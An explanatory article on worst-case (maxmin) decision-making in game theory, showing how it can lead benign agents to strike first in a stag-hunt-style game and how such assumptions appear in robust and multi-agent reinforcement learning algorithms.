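# Worst-case assumptions about other agents and the risk of striking first

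## What it means to plan for the worst another agent could do

Worst-case planning is a way to choose an action when the result depends partly on someone else. For each available action, the planner asks what the most harmful reply would be, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Game theorists have studied this rule since the 1920s. Engineers now build versions of it into software that learns by trial and reward, reasoning that a system able to withstand the most damaging opponent will also cope with a milder one. Mathematicians have proved the rule right for one class of situations. Outside that class, the action it selects is sometimes an attack on a party that did not want to fight, and the attack gives that party a reason to fight back.

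### Agents, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, an agent is anything that acts on its preferences, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A game consists of the agents (the players), the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player values an outcome, and they need not be money. Only their relative spacing matters, so doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding the same amount to each, does not change that player's choices. A player unsure of what the other will do can calculate an action's expected payoff by weighting each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results.

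Game theorists usually assume that players are self-interested. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out that a self-interested agent need not want to harm others or care only about itself. It has its own view of which states of the world are good, and that view can include good things happening to others. Whether another player is an enemy therefore depends on the payoffs.

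In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, the usual example, two players each show a coin, and one player keeps both coins if the faces match while the other keeps both if they differ. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. Two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules are in a general-sum game, because both do well if they settle on the same convention and badly if they don't.

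A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be a single action or a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit a player who favors one side.

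The maxmin strategy, also called the security strategy, does not require a player to think about what the other wants, as equilibrium reasoning does. It is the strategy whose worst possible outcome is best, and the payoff it guarantees is the security value. If u(s, t) is the player's payoff when it plays s and the other plays t, the player chooses s to maximise the minimum of u(s, t) over all t.

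In his lecture notes *Zero Sum Games*, Rubinstein (2005) describes a player who plans for the worst as one who assumes that, whatever he does, the other will act to hurt him as much as possible. Rubinstein suggests that this can be either a decision rule, to always assume the worst and limit the disaster, or a forecast that the opponent will anticipate the player's choice and respond with whatever is best for the opponent. The two are equivalent only if what is best for the opponent is also worst for the player.

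### Why the assumption is exact in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, an opponent looking after itself and an opponent trying to harm the player make the same choice, because the opponent's payoff is the player's own with the sign reversed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 rests on this. In the modern form given by Shoham and Leyton-Brown, every Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives each player exactly its security value, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does.

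The core of the proof starts from any equilibrium, in which player A uses strategy s, player B uses strategy t, and A receives v.

- B is playing its best response to s. Since B gains whatever A loses, B's best response is the one that pushes A's payoff as low as s allows. So v is the worst that can happen to A while A plays s.
- Suppose A switched to some other strategy. Against t it would get v at most, because s was already A's best response to t. The worst case of the other strategy is therefore no better than v.
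- So no strategy has a better worst case than s, and s is a maxmin strategy.

In Matching Pennies, A wins if both players show the same side of their coins, and B wins otherwise. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and A shows heads with probability q. A's expected payoff is then 2q − 1 if B shows heads and 1 − 2q if B shows tails. If B knows q, B will choose the side that gives A the lower payoff. A's best choice against such an opponent is q = 1/2, which makes both payoffs 0. A's equilibrium payoff is also 0.

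Pessimism doesn't reduce A's average winnings here against an opponent who plays well. Against someone who always shows heads, however, the half-and-half strategy earns 0 on average when A could have won every round. Still, the fear behind the pessimism is accurate, since B would exploit any opening.

The proof uses the zero-sum condition in only one step, where it goes from "B does what is best for B" to "B does what is worst for A". In a general-sum game that step can fail, and the maxmin player then guards against an action that the opponent could take only by acting against its own interest. The maxmin player still gets at least its security value whatever the others do, but that value is no longer guaranteed to be close to what the player could have had.

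People have reasons to use the rule anyway. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world*, study players who use the rule in positive-sum games, where the total to share out can grow. They note that a maxmin player needs to know only its own payoffs, and that players need not agree on which of several equilibria they are in. A computer can also find maxmin strategies efficiently, while no fast general method is known for finding equilibria that involve randomising. They also construct games in which two maxmin players both do better than two equilibrium players would, so using the rule outside zero-sum games is not always a mistake.

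Planning for the worst can mean giving up a large gain, as an example in Shoham and Leyton-Brown shows. A player chooses between two actions. The bold one yields 100 if the other player goes left and slightly less than 1 if the other goes right, while the safe one yields 2 or 1. Maxmin selects the safe action, and so passes up a possible gain of 98 to avoid a possible loss of almost nothing. If the other player is unpredictable but not malicious, they suggest, it can make more sense to minimise regret, the gap between what a player got and the most it could have got against what the other actually did. Minimising regret clearly favours the bold action.

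In that example the pessimist harms mainly itself. Things get worse when the safe action is to attack somebody.

### The first-strike game

Two agents, A and B, must each either wait or strike without seeing what the other does. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A strikes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both agents. An agent that strikes while the other waits gets 6, which is less than it would get from peace because even a successful attack brings losses. If both strike, each gets 2. An agent that waits while the other strikes gets 0, the worst outcome.

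A maxmin player chooses the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. The worst A can get is 0 if it waits and 2 if it strikes, so A strikes. Randomising does not help, because if A strikes with probability q and B strikes, A's expected payoff is 2q, which is highest when q is 1. B has the same payoffs, so if it follows the same rule, it strikes too. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 10 by both waiting, which both preferred.

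A finds its maxmin strategy from its own payoffs alone, so it ignores how B's actions affect B. In Matching Pennies B gains by harming A, but here the column for B shows that striking a waiting A lowers B's own payoff from 10 to 6. A has protected itself against an act that would make B worse off.

Still, A's fear has some basis. If B expected A to strike, B would get 2 by striking and 0 by waiting. The game has an equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both strike, because each agent's best action is to match the other's. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt one another.

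An agent that maximises its expected payoff has to ask how likely an attack is. Let p be the probability that B strikes. Then:

- waiting pays 10(1 − p) on average;
- striking pays 6(1 − p) + 2p.

Striking is better when 2p is greater than 4(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 2/3. This is the strike threshold, the probability of attack above which an expected-payoff maximiser strikes first. Written out with the payoffs, it is

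(10 − 6) / ((10 − 6) + (2 − 0)) = 4/6 = 2/3.

The 4 is what A loses if it strikes a counterpart who would have waited. The 2 is what A loses if it waits for a counterpart who strikes. The threshold weighs one mistake against the other, and here the needless attack is twice as costly as the misplaced trust. (An agent that had to pick one action outright and wanted to minimise its worst regret would wait, for the same reason.)

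The threshold depends on the stakes. If peace were worth 1,000 to each side, A would need to be more than 99.7 per cent sure of an attack before striking. If a surprise attack were ruinous, leaving the victim with −30 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/9, and even an agent that isn't especially cautious would strike on a fairly slight suspicion. So a first strike is not by itself evidence of worst-case planning.

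The maxmin agent, by contrast, has no threshold. It strikes whether the chance of attack is nine in ten or one in a million, provided it considers an attack possible at all. It compares only the worst payoff from striking, which is 2, with the worst payoff from not striking, which is 0. Raising the value of peace to 1,000 doesn't change its choice, because mutual peace is not the worst outcome of either action.

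### Preemption, prevention and the benign agent

Preemption means attacking because one expects the other side to attack soon. A preventive attack answers a more distant danger, such as a rival that is growing stronger. Israel's strike on Egyptian forces in 1967 is the textbook case of preemption, while its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility, against a possible future threat, fits the preventive label better. The first-strike game is about preemption. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) write in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory of conflict, that preemptive war requires an advantage from striking first, or at least the perception of one.

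That advantage is easy to confuse with what game theorists call a first-mover advantage, as Martínez Ordóñez warns in *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage*. A player has a first-mover advantage if they do better going first in a sequential version of the game than when both players choose at once. Suppose A moves first in the first-strike game and B sees the move before choosing. If A strikes, B strikes back and A gets 2. If A waits, B's best reply is also to wait, and A gets 10. An agent should therefore wait if it moves first and the other agent will see its move. The pressure to strike comes from having to choose without seeing what the other agent does.

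Both agents in the game are benign, meaning that each prefers mutual peace to attacking a peaceful counterpart and would strike only if it expected the other to strike. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar type, the "security-seeker", who would rather not fight but will try to strike first if the opponent seems to be planning an attack. They contrast this type with the "dominant strategy hawk", for whom attacking is best whatever the other side does. The benign agents would become hawks if the payoff for striking a waiting counterpart were 11 instead of 6. Each would then gain by striking no matter what it expected, and the game would become the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is mutual attack. Peace between benign agents can fail only because of what they expect of each other, or because they follow a decision rule that makes them act as if they expected the worst. The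 economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic analysis of how such expectations reinforce one another.

A maxmin agent need not believe that its counterpart is hostile, but it acts as if it did. Acting this way can make a belief in the counterpart's hostility self-fulfilling or self-confirming. A self-fulfilling belief starts false and becomes true because the agent acts on it, as when A strikes a benign B out of fear and B, expecting another attack, strikes in the next encounter. A self-confirming belief can be false and persist because the agent's own behaviour produces no evidence against it. If A strikes every newcomer on sight, it never finds out which of them would have waited.

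Someone who cannot tell hostile strangers from benign ones will suffer severely if they trust a hostile one. It is an open question when planning for the worst provokes the attack it is meant to guard against.

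## When the safest action is an attack: security strategies against equilibrium play

A player in a Nash equilibrium never expects less than its security value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a short proof. Suppose B plays its part in some equilibrium. A could reply with its maxmin strategy, which guarantees A at least its security value whatever B does. A's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to B's, so its expected payoff must be at least as high.

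The first-strike game has three equilibria. In one, both sides keep the peace and each gets 10. In another, both attack and each gets 2. In the third, each side attacks with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between its two actions, and each has an expected payoff of about 3.3. Attacking guarantees each side its security value of 2, so two maxmin players both attack and end up in the worst of the three equilibria.

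Equilibrium play guarantees each player at least its security value only when both players expect the same equilibrium. If A waits because it expects the peaceful equilibrium, and B strikes because it expects the hostile one, both have played equilibrium strategies, but A gets 0, less than its security value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a larger game that has two equilibria and in which each player can secure 2. Players who choose between the equilibria at random choose different ones half the time, get nothing when they do, and average only 1.75.

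### Equal payoffs from different strategies

In some games the maxmin guarantee seems to cost nothing, and game theorists have disagreed about how to play them. Here is an example.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **A plays bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one of the players would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium involves randomising. If B plays left half the time, A gets 3 on average from either row, and if A plays top half the time, B gets 3 on average from either column. Neither player can then gain by switching, so the equilibrium is for both to mix half and half.

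To find A's maxmin strategy, let q be the probability that A plays top. A's expected payoff is 6 − 4q if B goes left and 4q if B goes right. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 3/4, where A's expected payoff is 3 whatever B does. By the same calculation, B's maxmin strategy is to play left with probability 1/4, which also guarantees B an expected payoff of 3.

Each player can expect 3 from the equilibrium or guarantee 3 by maxmin, but the strategies differ. A's equilibrium mixture gives A 4 if B goes left and 2 if B goes right. It averages 3 only if B mixes in the right proportions, and A gains nothing over maxmin by relying on B to do so.

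The economist John Harsanyi named such games "unprofitable" and argued in the 1960s that rational players should use their maxmin strategies in them. Aumann and Maschler were less sure in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they did not know what to recommend, though maxmin seemed preferable to them. Their paper also gave examples that cast doubt on minimax play in zero-sum games with several moves, and Davis remarked in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1974) that they had reopened matters long considered settled. By 1985 Aumann was firmer about unprofitable games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote him as saying that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

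This advice stops being good once both players know that both will follow it. If A knows that B will go left a quarter of the time, A gets 3.5 from playing top every time and only 3 from its maxmin mixture. If B knows that A will play top three quarters of the time, B gets 4.5 from always going left. Both therefore have a reason to deviate, and at least one player still will until both play half and half. A theory of rational play that both players know and believe can therefore recommend only this equilibrium. Someone who has no such theory about the other player still has a good reason to take the guaranteed 3. Much of the dispute is about how confidently a player can predict the other, and experiments have not settled it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven cite work by Morgan and Sefton (2002), whose subjects sometimes favoured maxmin and sometimes the equilibrium.

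Ismail shows that giving each player one extra action can make maxmin unattractive in these games. He starts from a game like the one above, in which one player can secure 3 and the other 4, and adds an action called "trick" for each of them. A player who chooses trick always gets 0. A player who chooses one of the old actions now loses a tiny amount if the other plays trick. Trick is therefore the only action that guarantees 0, so both maxmin players choose it and get 0. The old equilibrium survives, because a player who switched from it to trick would give up 3 or 4 to get 0.

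His remedy is to suppose that the players have agreed, openly or tacitly, on a pair of actions. Each player then values the agreement at the worst payoff it could receive, counting only departures from which the other player would gain. In the first-strike game, B would drop from 10 to 6 if it broke an agreement to wait. A can therefore rule that out and value the agreement at 10, while it values an agreement to strike at 2. This method is still cautious, but it takes the opponent's interests into account and selects peace. Unlike maxmin, it requires A to know B's payoffs.

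In one three-action game, Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that pessimists do better than equilibrium players. The only equilibrium without randomising pays each player 5, while two maxmin players get 6 each. That outcome is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 7 by switching to another action. Maxmin players don't switch because that action has a bad worst case. Across all the symmetric three-action games of this type, the researchers found that neither rule did better on balance. They also prove that when each player has two actions, mutual maxmin can never be better for both players than every equilibrium.

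### When a pessimist gives way

The maxmin rule does not inherently favour aggression. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A drives on** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

The worst A can get is 2 if it swerves and 0 if it drives on, so a maxmin driver swerves. Two maxmin drivers get 5 each, more than the average of 3.2 each gets in the equilibrium where both randomise. In that equilibrium, each drives on with probability 3/5 and they crash 36 per cent of the time. In the other two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. A maxmin driver does badly only against someone who knows its rule, who can safely drive on and take 8.

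The stag hunt, which has the same payoffs as the first-strike game, is a closer comparison. A maxmin hunter goes for the hare for the same reason a maxmin agent strikes first. But the hare hunter attacks nobody. The partner who waits for the stag comes home with nothing, as he would have if he had hunted alone, while the victim of a first strike loses something it would have kept if the attacker had not existed. A payoff table doesn't show this difference, because a 0 can stand for either outcome.

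Suppose either agent in the first-strike game can also withdraw, which pays 3 for certain. The worst payoff is now 0 from waiting, 2 from striking and 3 from withdrawing, so a maxmin agent withdraws. It gives up the 10 that peace would have brought but harms no one.

With this option available, the maxmin agent can be less dangerous than one that weighs probabilities. Suppose an expected-payoff maximiser thinks the chance of an attack is 70 per cent and is sure the other side will not withdraw. It expects 3 from waiting, 3.2 from striking and 3 from withdrawing, so it strikes. It would strike at any probability between 2/3 and 3/4, and withdraw at any higher probability. The maxmin agent withdraws in all of these cases, but would go back to striking if withdrawing yielded only 1.

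A maxmin player attacks when attacking has a better worst case than every harmless action. Suppose A can only wait or strike, and is always worse off if B attacks. The worst case for either action is then that B attacks, so A strikes if its payoff from fighting back is higher than its payoff from giving in.

| Game | Better reply to an attack | Better reply to restraint | Maxmin player |
|---|---|---|---|
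| First-strike game | Attack (2 against 0) | Restraint (10 against 6) | Attacks |
| Chicken | Restraint (2 against 0) | Attack (8 against 5) | Holds back |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Attack | Attack | Attacks |

A maxmin player's choice depends only on the first comparison, not on the second, which separates a benign agent from a predatory one. A benign agent and a predator that both use the maxmin rule will therefore make the same choice if they have the same payoffs from being attacked.

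### Aggression from fear and aggression from confidence

In the first-strike game, aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, so economists call the actions strategic complements. In Chicken it makes aggression less attractive, and the actions are called strategic substitutes. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the stag hunt and Chicken as models of two different kinds of conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, work out when each kind arises.

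In their model, two sides each hold part of a disputed territory, and either can challenge the other by sending forces to occupy more of it. Each side knows its own cost of challenging but not the other's. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger may have better odds in that fight than if both had challenged.

When both sides would lose a great deal from fighting, the game has strategic substitutes. A side that faces a challenge would rather concede, and each side is tempted to challenge because it expects the other to back down. Baliga and Sjöström think this fits the Cold War, and suggest that Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 because he was convinced the United States would not risk a major war over it. In their model, raising the losses from conflict can therefore make conflict more likely, because it encourages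 each side to gamble that the other will back down.

When fighting itself does little harm and moving first gives a large edge, the game can have strategic complements instead. A larger edge increases the loss from holding back if the other side challenges, which gives both sides a reason to challenge out of fear. It also increases the gain from challenging if the other side holds back, which gives both a reason to challenge out of greed. In the model, fear outweighs greed as long as each extra piece of land is worth less than the last, because losing territory then hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If the territory were valuable mainly as a whole, greed would outweigh fear and the game would have strategic substitutes.

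Two worst-case planners would keep the peace in Chicken and go to war in the first-strike game. The Cold War case doesn't show that cautious parties will hold back whenever war would be terrible. Baliga and Sjöström's result about highly damaging conflict assumes that a side that holds back can always avoid a fight by conceding. They point out that if the danger were a surprise attack that led straight to conflict, severe damage from conflict and a large advantage from moving first could together make the two sides' actions strategic complements. The first-strike game is of that type because a waiting agent has no chance to concede before being attacked.

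### Risk dominance

If maxmin is too cautious, a player who doesn't know what to expect still needs a way to choose between two equilibria. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a criterion for this called risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action.

In the first-strike game, waiting has an average payoff of 5 against an opponent equally likely to strike or wait, while striking has an average payoff of 4, so waiting is risk-dominant. The strike threshold of 2/3 gives the same answer, since a 1/2 chance of attack is below it. Mutual waiting also gives both sides their highest payoff, so the two usual criteria for choosing between equilibria both select it, but a maxmin agent still strikes.

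Risk dominance can favour an attack too. Suppose striking a waiting counterpart yielded 9 instead of 6. Both agents would still prefer peace, which yields 10, but the strike threshold would fall to 1/3. An agent that thought its counterpart equally likely to strike or wait would expect 5.5 from striking and 5 from waiting, so it would strike. Risk dominance, like the strike threshold but unlike maxmin, depends on how much an agent loses by each mistake.

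### Degrees of pessimism

Few people are pure maxmin players or pure calculators of odds. In many situations a player has a guess about what the other will do but little confidence in it. Economists say that such a player faces ambiguity, and a player who prefers known odds to unknown ones is ambiguity-averse. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2005), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, use a formula that covers the whole range. A player values each action at

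λ × (best payoff) + γ × (worst payoff) + (1 − λ − γ) × (expected payoff),

where λ is the player's degree of optimism, γ is its degree of pessimism, and the rest is its confidence in its own forecast. With λ and γ both at 0, the player maximises expected payoff. With γ at 1, it uses maxmin.

The formula shows how much pessimism rules out peace in the first-strike game. If A expects B to wait but has some pessimism and no optimism, waiting is worth 10(1 − γ) to A and striking is worth 6 − 4γ, so A strikes if γ is above 2/3. Pessimism has the same effect here as a belief that B might attack, and the limit equals the strike threshold. If A instead expects B to strike but has some optimism, waiting is worth 10λ and striking is worth 2 + 4λ, so A waits if λ is above 1/3. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium when both sides are pessimistic enough, and peace is the only one when both are optimistic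 enough.

Eichberger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a game of peace-making. Each of two parties to a conflict chooses how much effort to put into peace, from 0 to 1, and loses c for each unit of effort. Full effort by both brings peace, which is worth 1 to each. Anything less brings each of them only a small number ε times the square of their combined effort. If c lies between ε and 1 − ε, the game has two equilibria without randomising, one with full effort from both and one with no effort from either. Full effort is the only equilibrium when the parties are optimistic enough, and no effort is the only one when they are pessimistic enough.

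With ε at 0.2 and c at 0.5, for instance, peace is worth 0.5 to each side after costs. A party that makes the full effort alone ends up with −0.3, and one that leaves the effort to the other gets 0.2. A party that expects full cooperation still gives up once its pessimism is above one half. The safest action in this game is to do nothing, and that is what causes the harm. The authors think this middle range of costs is the realistic one for conflicts such as Northern Ireland and the Middle East, although they offer the model as a stylised illustration and do not test it against either case.

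In their business examples, pessimism can raise or lower prices. When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a pessimistic firm worries that its rival will flood the market, so it usually produces less, and prices go up. When they compete by setting prices, it worries that its rival will undercut it, so it cuts its own price. Output choices are strategic substitutes, like the moves in Chicken, while prices are strategic complements, like the moves in the first-strike game.

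Pure pessimism can also fail to select any action. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, describes two people who want to meet at one of four places along a street. Each would like a place close to home, but neither knows where the other lives. Suppose one of them goes to one end or the other, depending on where she lives. The second person might miss her wherever he goes, so all four places have the same worst case. Under the worst-case rule, he has no reason to avoid even the two middle places, where she is certain not to be. By Nehama's formula, more than 96 per cent of the possible combinations of plans in this game are equilibria under the rule.

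Nehama's solution is to break ties by comparing best outcomes, which could matter between armed rivals. Suppose that in the first-strike game a mutual attack paid 0 instead of 2, because retaliation would ruin the attacker as thoroughly as a surprise attack ruins its victim. Waiting and striking would then have the same worst case, so maxmin would not favour either. An agent that broke the tie by the best outcome would wait, since peace pays 10 and a successful strike only 6. If striking first limited the damage even slightly, there would be no tie and the agent would strike.

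Players might also do better if they could choose how pessimistic to be. In *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2009), Lee and Walrand study two firms that choose how much to produce. Each knows its own costs but only a range for the other's. Before choosing its output, each firm becomes either an optimist, who assumes that its rival will produce as little as is plausible, or a pessimist, who assumes the most. Lee and Walrand prove that pessimism cannot be the better attitude for both firms regardless of what the other does. They extend the result to a broader class of symmetric games, where pessimism cannot be the better choice in all circumstances for either player, though it may be in some.

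Nevertheless, both firms would earn more if both were pessimists, because together they would produce less and keep the price up. If costs are low enough, the choice of attitude is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each firm does better by becoming an optimist. Lee and Walrand also find that full pessimism almost never gives a firm the best guaranteed profit. Full optimism does if costs are at most a quarter of the highest price any customer would pay. The optimist produces more, and its rival responds by producing less.

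This advantage depends on the rival knowing the firm's attitude. In the first-strike game, visible optimism would help for a different reason, because a benign agent does best to wait if it knows its counterpart will wait. But it would encourage an attack from an agent that gains from attacking a peaceful counterpart.

Ambiguity can even support peace when players create it on purpose. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013) lets players base their actions on a draw from an urn whose contents are only partly known, such as one with between thirty and fifty red balls out of a hundred. Sass applies this to a peace negotiation whose only Nash equilibrium is war, and finds a new equilibrium that results in peace, although all the players dislike ambiguity. Two ambiguity-averse players who face the same urn can each plan for the mixture that is worst for them, so a single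 vague threat can deter both at once more strongly than any threat with known odds could.

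## How worst-case assumptions are built into learning algorithms

A player with a payoff table can find its maxmin strategy with simple arithmetic, but a robot or game-playing program faces thousands of linked decisions and usually has to learn the payoffs as it goes. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such programs. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less.

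Researchers have added worst-case assumptions to this process in several ways. The adversary may be an imagined change in how the world behaves, a second program trained to hinder the first, or real players whose motives the algorithm ignores.

### When the environment is the adversary

A Markov decision process describes a single agent making decisions in sequence. If the agent takes action a in state s, it receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The value of a state, V(s), is the highest return the agent can expect from there. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning*, give the standard equation for it, known as the Bellman equation:

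V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A program can solve the equation by guessing a value for every state, then applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent does not fully trust P. It considers a whole collection of possible transition probabilities, the uncertainty set U(s, a), and plans for the worst of them. The robust Bellman equation is:

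V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose a delivery robot can take an icy ramp or a longer route that never fails. Delivery is worth 10 by the ramp, 8 by the long route because it takes more time, and nothing if the robot slips. The robot's best estimate of the chance of slipping is 5 per cent, so the ramp is worth 9.5 on average and an ordinary planner takes it. If the robot's test runs cannot rule out a chance as high as 25 per cent, the ramp is worth only 7.5 on average in the worst case, and a robust planner takes the long route. If more tests lower that upper limit to 15 per cent, the ramp is worth at least 8.5 on average and both planners take it.

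The adversary is imaginary. It chooses the transition probabilities within the uncertainty set that lower the robot's return most. Ice has no motives, so assuming the worst about it wrongs no one, and the only downside is an occasional detour.

The equation works one state and one action at a time, which requires the uncertainty set to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, cite Iyengar (2005) among the works behind this condition, which makes the problem practical to compute. It can also make the planner more pessimistic than the situation warrants. Suppose a guard stands behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for choosing the unguarded door, 0 for the guarded one, and 3 for staying put. A robot that picks a door at random has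 an expected reward of 5 wherever the guard is. A rectangular set, however, lets the adversary put the guard behind whichever door the robot is evaluating. Both doors then have a value of 0, so the robot stays put and gets 3.

A designer can also train the adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) train a program to control a simulated body, such as a walker or a swimmer, while a second program learns which forces on the body will destabilise it. The second program's reward is the negative of the first's. Across five simulated bodies, they report steadier training, better performance when test conditions differ from training conditions, and better results than the baseline even with no adversary present. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) also train a control policy in a minimax contest with an adversarial disturbance.

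In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn a policy from a fixed log of past decisions, without experimenting. An ordinary learner tends to choose actions whose estimated values are high only because of a few lucky entries in the log. Pessimistic methods correct for this by subtracting a margin from each action's estimated value, with a larger margin where the log has fewer entries. In effect, this treats each estimate as if an adversary had set its error to the most damaging plausible value.

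Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each action's average payoff can lead a learner to attack even when no one has assumed that the other side is hostile. Suppose a log of first-strike games contains 400 encounters in which the agent struck and 4 in which it waited, and the counterpart waited every time. Striking had an average payoff of 6 and waiting had an average payoff of 10. If the margin is 10 divided by the square root of the number of encounters in which the agent took that action, striking scores 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and waiting scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the learner strikes. If the agent had waited in 9 encounters instead of 4, waiting would score about 6.7 and the learner would wait.

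### When the other player is the adversary

A Markov decision process does not model a second agent with its own aims. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman pointed out that such a model treats other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games, in which the next state and the rewards depend on what every agent does. His algorithm covers only two players with exactly opposed goals, and he noted that this restriction rules out cooperation. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that the idea came from wanting to apply reinforcement learning to a competitive video game called "sumo".

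Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps a table of values Q(s, a, o), each an estimate of the learner's return if it takes action a in state s while the opponent takes action o. Ordinary Q-learning values a state by its best action. Minimax-Q values it by its security value:

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π is a set of probabilities for the learner's own actions, and the sum runs over those actions. After each move, the algorithm blends its old estimate with a new one, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the value of the state it reached.

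The first-strike game illustrates one such update, or backup. Suppose A can stay at home for a guaranteed payoff of 3, or go to meet B. Meeting B has no immediate payoff but leads to the first-strike game, whose payoffs A has already learned. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, the old and new estimates have equal weight, and A's current estimate for meeting B is 6.

1. A values the first-strike game at its security value, 2.
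2. The new estimate for meeting B is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
3. The updated entry is half of 6 plus half of 1.8, which is 3.9.

Repeated updates bring the entry down to 1.8, so A eventually stays at home. Pessimism about one encounter has lowered the value of the steps that lead to it. A harms nobody by staying at home, but it will strike if it has to meet B for some other reason.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, extended the method to games that are not zero-sum. The learner uses the minimax rule for opponents labelled as foes and assumes that friends will help it reach its best outcome. If A treats B as a friend, it values the first-strike game at 10, so its new estimate for meeting B is 9 and the first update raises the entry from 6 to 7.5. A then goes to the meeting and waits, and gets 10 if B is benign and 0 if B strikes.

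*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the algorithm always converges, meaning that its estimates settle down, but that it needs the type of relationship specified in advance. A third algorithm, Nash-Q, needs no label for the relationship. It calculates an equilibrium from all the players' rewards, so it has to observe the other players' rewards, and its tables grow exponentially with the number of players. Its convergence proof also doesn't hold if a game has several equilibria with different values, as the first-strike game does, because different agents may then update towards different ones. Minimax-Q avoids that difficulty because a game has only one security value.

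Programs that play board games with three or more players face the same choice when they look ahead. Paranoid search assumes that all the other players are allied against the program. This reduces the game to two sides, so the program can skip unpromising lines of play, as chess programs do, and search more deeply.

Suppose A can leave its border open or raid its two neighbours, and the neighbours move after A. A raid gives A 3 whatever they do. If A leaves the border open and both neighbours stay at home, A gets 5 and they get 4 each. If one neighbour invades alone, it gets 1 and A gets 4. If both invade, they get 2 each and A gets nothing. Each neighbour does best to stay at home whatever the other does. Paranoid search assumes that the neighbours will act together to minimise A's payoff, so it values the open border at 0 and chooses the raid.

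### Small pushes in a hostile direction

Minimax-Q can check every action an opponent might take because its games have only a few. A vehicle's speed or direction can take any value in a range, and searching the whole range for the worst action at every training step would be too slow. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the search with a small change to the other agents' actions, in a direction that harms the learning agent.

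Their algorithm, M3DDPG, extends an earlier one called MADDPG, in which each agent has two neural networks. The actor chooses the agent's action from what that agent can observe. The critic, which operates only during training, estimates the agent's return from everyone's observations and actions. M3DDPG adds three steps:

1. For every other agent j, it calculates how the learner's estimated return would change if j's action changed slightly.
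2. It moves j's action a short distance in the direction that lowers the learner's return fastest. In symbols, the new action is a_j − α × (the gradient of Q_i with respect to a_j), where Q_i is the learner's critic and α sets the size of the step.
3. It trains both the critic and the actor as if the other agents had taken these altered actions.

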